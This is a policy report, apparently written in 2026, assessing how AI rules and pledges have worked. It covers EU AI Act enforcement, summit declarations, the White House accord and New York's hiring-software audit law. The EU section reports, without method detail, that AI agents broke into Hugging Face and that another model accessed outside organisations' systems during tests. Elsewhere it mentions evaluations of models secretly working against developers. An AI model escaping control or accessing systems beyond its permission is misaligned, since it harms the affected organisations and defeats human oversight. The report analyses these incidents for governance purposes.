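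The evidence that some companies did little is firmer. Once the Commission could send formal requests, it sent one set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish had existed for a year by then, although some of these companies may have had only older models, whose deadline is 2027. It seems the cooperative approach reached companies willing to cooperate, and the others waited for enforcement.

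The staged start was probably better than allowing no time to prepare, but it is more doubtful that it needed a full year without any power to demand information. Legislators could have allowed requests for information from the first day and postponed only the fines.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to make them, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests asked about training data. A second set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release.

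The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is supervising AI systems rather than the models underneath them, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. But under Article 91, which covers models, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine a provider that does not.

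Every company replied, and the Commission was still analysing the answers in November, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, a report in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias on a briefing by Virkkunen that month.

The most sensitive questions were about AI systems escaping. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

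On 6 November the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still did not have complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The EU was still better informed than California, whose officials decided that OpenAI had not been required to report to them.

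Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. That is true in the everyday sense of "investigating", but Virkkunen told the Portuguese reporters a few weeks later that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was "also possible". By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision or fine against a model provider under the Act.

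### Does the Act apply to a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers think that the Commission has no authority over them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warn that its rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to an AFP report, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

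The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that it can enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. It is hard to see how a provider could reduce the risk of losing control of a model if the duty began only after the risky tests had ended. The critics rely on the wording of the exemption, which has no exception for tests that go wrong.

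Whether the exemption applies may depend as much on which models the agents ran on as on its wording. It covers models that are not yet on the market, so OpenAI would find it harder to rely on if some of the agents ran on a model that customers could already use. That may be one reason the Commission asked which models were involved.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, took a middle position, telling AFP that the Act requires developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that the recent incidents happened before that. The dispute will probably last until the Commission issues a decision and a company challenges it in court. As in California, the outcome depends on a definition, in this case whether a test that spills over into other companies' servers still counts as a test.

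### Few staff and a slow record

In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AFP later put the total at about 125. Benifei considers this staffing nowhere near enough. But the office has a new lead scientific adviser for model testing, a complaint form and a channel for whistleblowers. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

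The office's right to test a model is of little use if it cannot get access to the model. After the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, the EU needed months to get access for its tests, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. More than two years after the law entered into force, Finland and Estonia asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. They made the request before a November summit of EU leaders on AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

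The Commission does not always avoid fights with American companies, though some people doubt it wants one while President Trump opposes regulating them. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a better guide to how fast it acts. It has supervised the largest platforms under that law since April 2023 and has opened more than a dozen proceedings. By December 2026 it had fined three companies: Temu, AliExpress and X. Some of the other cases have run for years, as inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* notes. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and it would rather improve the services than collect fines.

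On the day the ban on nudification systems began to apply, the Commission again used the older Digital Services Act, sending questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services. That law suits companies that distribute such apps but did not make them.

Four months without a fine is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI Act will work. But if cases under the Act take as long as those against the platforms, a fine for the escapes of 2026 might come after OpenAI and Anthropic have retired the models involved.

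## Summit declarations and voluntary pledges, from Bletchley to the White House accord

The European Commission can fine a developer, though it may be slow to do so, but nobody can fine a government for ignoring a summit declaration or a company for breaking a voluntary pledge. These agreements are not enacted, and they usually have no application date and no authority in charge. It is still possible to check whether the signatories kept their promises if those promises were specific.

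Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026.

| Summit | Who agreed to what | Promise an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None in the declaration; some developers separately agreed to testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration by ten countries and the EU; a ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU; commitments by 16 companies, later 20 | Companies would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit; ministers would aim for shared risk thresholds by then |
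| Paris, February 2025 | A statement by about 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or the UK | None on dangerous models |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration by more than 80 countries, including the US, the UK and China | None on dangerous models |

### Bletchley and the promise of early access

Bletchley's main achievement was bringing the United States and China to agree that frontier AI carries serious risks that they should work on together. The UK government (2023) called the declaration a world first. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It encourages them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but does not require them to.

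The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing.

Four developers agreed to let the new British institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, almost six months later, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British government whether it would seek mandatory commitments, a government spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

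Access did improve, and by 2026 the British institute was finding vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their safety documents. But the companies decided when to keep the promise. A funder who checked it after six months would have called it a failure, and after two and a half years a partial success.

### Seoul's deadline

The company commitments made in Seoul are the best test of a voluntary promise in AI policy, because they specified which document was due, when, and from which companies. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the total had risen to 20 by 7 February 2025, days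 before the Paris summit.

Each company promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported the strongest clause, a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not adequately reduce the model's risks.

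By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies of this kind. Ten had made the commitments in Seoul, and the other two, Nvidia and Magic, had joined later. So 12 of the 20 signatories had kept the promise on time or roughly on time. The other eight were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's list still had 12 names in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

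The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and the summit opened on the tenth. But the commitments did not prompt the frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were published in 2023, months before Seoul. The pledge seems to have worked on companies that cared about their reputation in Washington and Brussels but had not yet written a framework.

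The pledge worked less well on what the frameworks contained. A count of published frameworks would have included xAI's from February, but that version was a draft that covered only future models. The company said it would produce a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published the final version in August.

The commitments also left companies free to rewrite their frameworks, and at least two soon loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against some kinds of insiders, shortly before it released a model that triggered the standard. Both companies published the changes and had arguments for them. OpenAI can say that holding back alone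 does little good if a less careful company has already released something equally dangerous. But that is the situation in which keeping the Seoul promise not to deploy would have put a company at a disadvantage.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to do the same. A framework published after that date is therefore weak evidence about whether voluntary promises work.

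Freshfields, a law firm, notes that ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. One such risk was a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. The governments never published a shared threshold, which would have let them judge companies by a common standard. The company commitments left each signatory to choose its own threshold.

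### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI shifted the focus away from catastrophe and toward access, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries signed it. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

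The summit did produce Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that started with $400 million, but the money was not meant to make frontier models safer.

A year later, more countries signed the New Delhi declaration than any of the earlier texts, and the United States signed again. The declaration described its own initiatives as voluntary and non-binding. Several frontier developers separately agreed to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages other than English. The data may help governments plan for changes in the job market, but neither commitment has much to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

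Over four summits, the number of signatories rose while the promises about dangerous models disappeared. A funder who measured progress by counting the countries that signed would have seen steady improvement, apart from the two refusals in Paris.

Later in 2026, after the summer's escapes, France led another declaration that came closer to the original subject. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and other countries endorsed it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. They agreed to share more information, including early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and to work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that people can compare models. This could fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because an early warning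 would not require anyone to have been hurt. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the text but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The best measurement of whether companies keep such promises covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to accept in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments were never part of Biden's executive order, so they stayed in place when President Trump revoked it.

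Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, or whether it limits which employees can access the model weights. They checked what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point only if this showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

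The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Protection of model weights was the weakest category. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits their other numbers. Only three companies met two of the three indicators and none met all three, so the companies can have earned at most 8 of the 48 available points, or about 17%.

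These scores depend on what companies disclose, and a company that guards its weights well has a reason not to publish how. A zero could therefore mean that its security is poor or that it published nothing. Other scores are too generous. Half of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio only because they made no models that produce them. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, since all of them belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Only seven could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

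The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven companies to sign scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later, 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would mean the White House had asked companies that were already careful to continue what they were doing. They recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after making a promise, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

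In an earlier check in 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on attack testing, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, which broadly matches the later scores. Newer scorecards use other criteria. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades a handful of leading developers on their general safety practices, and gave none of them better than a C+ in 2025. Its grades cannot be compared with the 53%, so it is unclear whether companies are keeping the 2023 commitments better or worse than before.

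### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the 2023 commitments under Biden, did not sign.

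Each company promised four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both

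Including training matters because the Hugging Face breach happened before release, during internal testing, and lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers that stage.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what the auditor must test, and the companies need not publish the results. The signatories did write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

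The commitment may be enforceable indirectly. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) that a public pledge could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a company that breaks it, since the commission polices deceptive business practices. The FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to prove deception. A company that promised "robust" controls can argue that its controls were robust even though agents got around them.

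Some lawmakers and advocacy groups had called for more before the accord. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, called on the companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with third parties to verify it. They presented it as a stopgap because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The accord has outside evaluators but does not address the pace of development. Two weeks after the lawmakers' call, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

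The accord has had more follow-up than the 2023 commitments. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group adopted its charter within two weeks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*), which would be about the start of February 2027.

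The task force met the six companies on 3 December and they agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September. Outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, but they will not know whether the auditor found anything or whether the board acted on it unless the company chooses to publish that information.

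In the week that California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord. The evaluators will get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

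This goes well beyond anything Wang and colleagues could award a point for in 2024, and it is a change in conduct inside a laboratory, where the earlier pledges had little visible effect. It is harder to say how much the accord contributed. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit, an FTC investigation and questions from the European Commission, and had already worked with outside evaluators for years. It also chose the evaluators itself and can presumably end the arrangement.

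### Institutions and shared evidence

Defenders of summits argue that a declaration, even if it binds no one, gets governments to set up bodies and agree on facts, which makes laws possible later. When the British government reported to Parliament on Bletchley, it listed results including the new AI Safety Institute, companies' published safety policies, and a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (UK Parliament).

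The institute is the strongest item because it has found flaws in developers' models. Sunak's government had already funded its predecessor, so Britain might well have had a testing body without a summit. But the summit gave the companies a reason to promise access publicly.

Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, where ministers backed further editions (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Full editions, each produced by about 100 experts, followed in January 2025 and February 2026, even as the summits moved away from AI safety. The report lets governments that disagree about regulation at least start from the same summary of the evidence. Yet no developer is known to have delayed a model or added a test because of it, and the countries that commissioned it have not turned its findings into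 the thresholds they promised in Seoul.

Company frameworks are a clearer case of pledges leading to law. Developers published them voluntarily, more of them did so because of Seoul, and California's legislature then cited the practice in SB 53, which made frameworks compulsory. This is roughly what defenders of declarations predict. However, SB 1047 would also have required a published safety protocol, and Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before Seoul, so the idea did not come from that summit. Seoul probably made the requirement easier to pass, because by 2025 the companies would have had trouble calling it unworkable when a dozen of them were already doing it.

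A voluntary pledge can also delay a law by giving politicians an alternative to cite. When Computer Weekly asked about mandatory rules, the British government cited the Seoul commitments. According to Baker Botts, the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president calls "tremendous self-policing". The accord is now the administration's main example. Anyone who funded work on the accord would need to know whether Congress would otherwise have passed something stronger. It probably would not have in 2026, because the draft federal bills had so little chance of passing.

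## A law whose compliance was measured: New York City's rules on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to expose racial and sex bias in the software that employers use to choose between candidates. It isn't meant to prevent catastrophes, but the city began enforcing it in July 2023, before any of the AI laws described so far took effect. Academics, civil liberties researchers and state auditors have since looked for its effects, and it has had more outside scrutiny than any law on frontier AI. Wang and colleagues could score the White House commitments because they knew which 16 companies had made them, but researchers who checked compliance with Local Law 144 had no list of the employers it covers, so they could not tell how many were breaking it.

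### What the law requires, and of whom

Many employers use software to sort job applications, for example by scoring each one and passing the highest scorers to a recruiter. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless they do three things:

- Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it.
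- Publish a summary of the results on their website.
- Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and what it will assess.

The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, which is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

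Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still ban discrimination. The idea was that if results were public, applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would want better software.

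The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The true maximum may be higher because missing notices count as separate violations.

The council's text covers software that "substantially assist[s]" or replaces human judgment, but does not explain how much assistance is substantial. The department's rules say that a tool counts if the employer does one of the following:

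- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

The law therefore covers an employer who gives the software's score slightly more weight than an interview, but not one who weights them equally. Two employers can use the same program on the same kind of applicant and have different duties. Each employer decides whether it is exempt. It does not have to register the tool or explain its decision to anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

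### Twenty months from passage to enforcement

The council passed the bill on 10 November 2021. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law the following month and was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The department proposed its first rules in September 2022, revised them in December and held two public hearings, according to CIO Dive. It postponed enforcement to 15 April and then to 5 July 2023, almost 20 months after the vote.

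During that time the department wrote the three tests above, which largely determine whom the law affects. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on the rulemaking that found industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. A funder who counted the council's vote as a success would have done so more than a year before anyone knew what the law covered.

### What the students found

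In late October and early November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job applicants and looked for the documents the law requires. Wright and colleagues assigned them 391 employers, chosen at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed what turned out not to be. The team also emailed the employers to let them correct mistakes.

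Of the 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. Eleven had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices.

The documents were also hard to find and understand. Students often ran out of time without finding anything, after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of these reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

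The sample leans toward employers who hire graduates for professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. These limits affect the count of notices more than the count of audits, because the law requires employers to publish the audit summary online.

### Why nobody could count the violations

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study does not show that. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an employer might have nothing visible on its website:

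1. It does not use a covered tool.
2. It uses one but has not heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.
4. It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
5. It has had an audit done and is keeping the results private.
6. It sends its notices by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents where nobody finds them.

Employers in the first group are acting lawfully, and those in the third may be. Those in the second, fourth and fifth groups are breaking the law if they use the tool on candidates in New York. An outsider cannot tell the seven groups apart, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but not all those the law required to comply. They call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing document does not show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law.

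Which employers must comply depends heavily on how the law defines the software it covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though some may have been wrong. Students found employers stating on their websites that they did not rely solely on software, which is not enough for an exemption. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

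The published results also look suspiciously good. Only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct, because some employers posted the same report as their software vendor. Those 13 contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share above that threshold, which does not match its own count.) Yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

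Employers with poor audit results have a good reason not to publish them. A poor ratio on a public website is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad result that breaking Local Law 144 is the safer choice. If so, the published results come mostly from employers with good ratios.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which ran until early November 2024 and took hundreds of hours, found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public collection, so changes in bias over time are very hard to follow. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and the researchers calculated that the missing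 data could often conceal ratios below 0.8.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because the human recruiters who replace the software are not audited and may be more biased than it was.

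### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested the complaint system by telephone, and repeated the department's check of 32 companies.

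The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. In September 2024 it told Columbia News Service that it had received none. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says "very few" arrived during the period the auditors examined, and *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, puts the number at two in two years.

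Part of the trouble was that calls to 311, the city's number for public services, often went to the wrong place. According to RiskTemplate, the auditors made 12 test calls, and only three reached the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labor department and told one to complain to the employer.

But fixing the telephone line would not have produced many more complaints. A rejected applicant usually hears nothing, or gets a short email, and does not know whether a program or a person made the decision. The department's guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Applicants would normally learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer who breaks the law by not sending one also withholds the details the department asks for.

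The check of the 32 companies is more damaging to the department because it did not depend on applicants. The department had found one problem at these companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned matters such as the quality of the employers' audits, the independence of the people who did them, and whether employers had posted the results properly. One company may account for several potential violations, so the figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

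All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published an audit, so they were the ones most visibly trying to comply. The check could not show anything about employers that had published nothing, and the more serious breaches would be among them.

The auditors blamed the department's methods. The department had a workbook for investigating possible violations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when it judged the 32 companies.

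### The city's response and the new commissioner

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the law's design and the department's methods would have hidden widespread non-compliance. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the problems the auditors had found.

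It is unclear whether the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's text lets city lawyers go to court to correct violations but does not mention inspections.

The department became much more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and that Levine has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September the department won a $131.5 million settlement from the delivery company DoorDash. That autumn it warned companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers.

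Little of this has visibly affected enforcement of Local Law 144. The DoorDash case was about delivery workers' pay. In February the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, which the hiring law also covers, but Mondaq's *An Update On NYC DWCP ‘Junk Fee, Subscription Trap’ And Other Initiatives* describes the notices as warnings about illegal fees and similar practices. The new staff could still help, since the department had blamed a lack of resources.

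Some states have since chosen different designs. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone publishes an audit. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants the trade name of the hiring software, which would help applicants complain, but it will not require audits. Connecticut employers will still have to judge whether the software's output was a "substantial factor" in a decision.

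### What carries over to frontier developers

Companies can less easily exempt themselves from a law when its thresholds are numerical. Developers decide for themselves whether they meet SB 53's thresholds, but few come close to them, and outsiders can roughly estimate a company's computing and revenue. Outsiders can therefore list the covered companies and check which have published a framework, much as METR did with the companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

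The New York problem also arises when a duty depends on a judgment the developer makes first. Under SB 53, a developer must decide whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether a new version differs enough from the last to need its own transparency report. In either case, if the developer decides the answer is no, it doesn't have to file a report.

The best remedy is to give regulators the power to formally request information from companies. The EU's AI Office did not know how many of the companies that had not published a summary of their training data were required to do so, but every company answered its formal requests. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power.

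Public complaints would work even worse for frontier AI than for hiring. A job applicant knows that she was rejected, but the people an escaped agent might harm would not know that a test was under way. However, a regulator of frontier AI could examine every company each year because there are only a handful, while no city department could do the same for all of New York's employers. Employees can also report what they see at work, and SB 53 protects some of those who do.

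Like the employers, frontier developers have a motive to keep bad results private, because a candid safety report can become evidence in a lawsuit. SB 53 reduces that risk by keeping incident reports out of the public record. This may make companies more willing to report, but it also prevents researchers from checking California's incident reports as the Cornell students checked New York's audits.

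## Policies outside AI whose effects were measured: treaties and lead paint laws

The Cornell students could count audit reports, but nobody measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. Researchers have been better able to assess some policies outside AI because they could measure what the policies were supposed to change, such as the volume of trade, the gases that destroy ozone or the lead in paint.

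### What 224 studies of treaties found

The world has more than 250,000 international treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to pull together the evidence on whether they work, using methods from medicine. A search of about 24,000 records found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Those 82 provided 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

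The studies measured different things, including trade, torture and air pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by team members Poirier and Hoffman. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a value above about 2 counts as statistically significant.

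The study sorted treaties into six policy areas. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in the other five areas (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) had no measurable effect overall. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was even associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and with worse human rights practices generally.

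Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Two studies of the Convention Against Torture, reported in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, loosely fit this explanation. One found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, and the other found that signatories were more likely to torture.

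### How strong is the finding about enforcement?

The team looked at four ways of holding governments to a treaty: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement, meaning sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". If the same is true of AI summit declarations, they are unlikely to achieve much, because they carry no sanctions.

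But few of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms. According to Down To Earth, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had them, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The conclusion about enforcement outside trade and finance seems to rest on the two environmental treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons. The comparison is more balanced in trade and finance, and Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that those treaties worked with or without enforcement.

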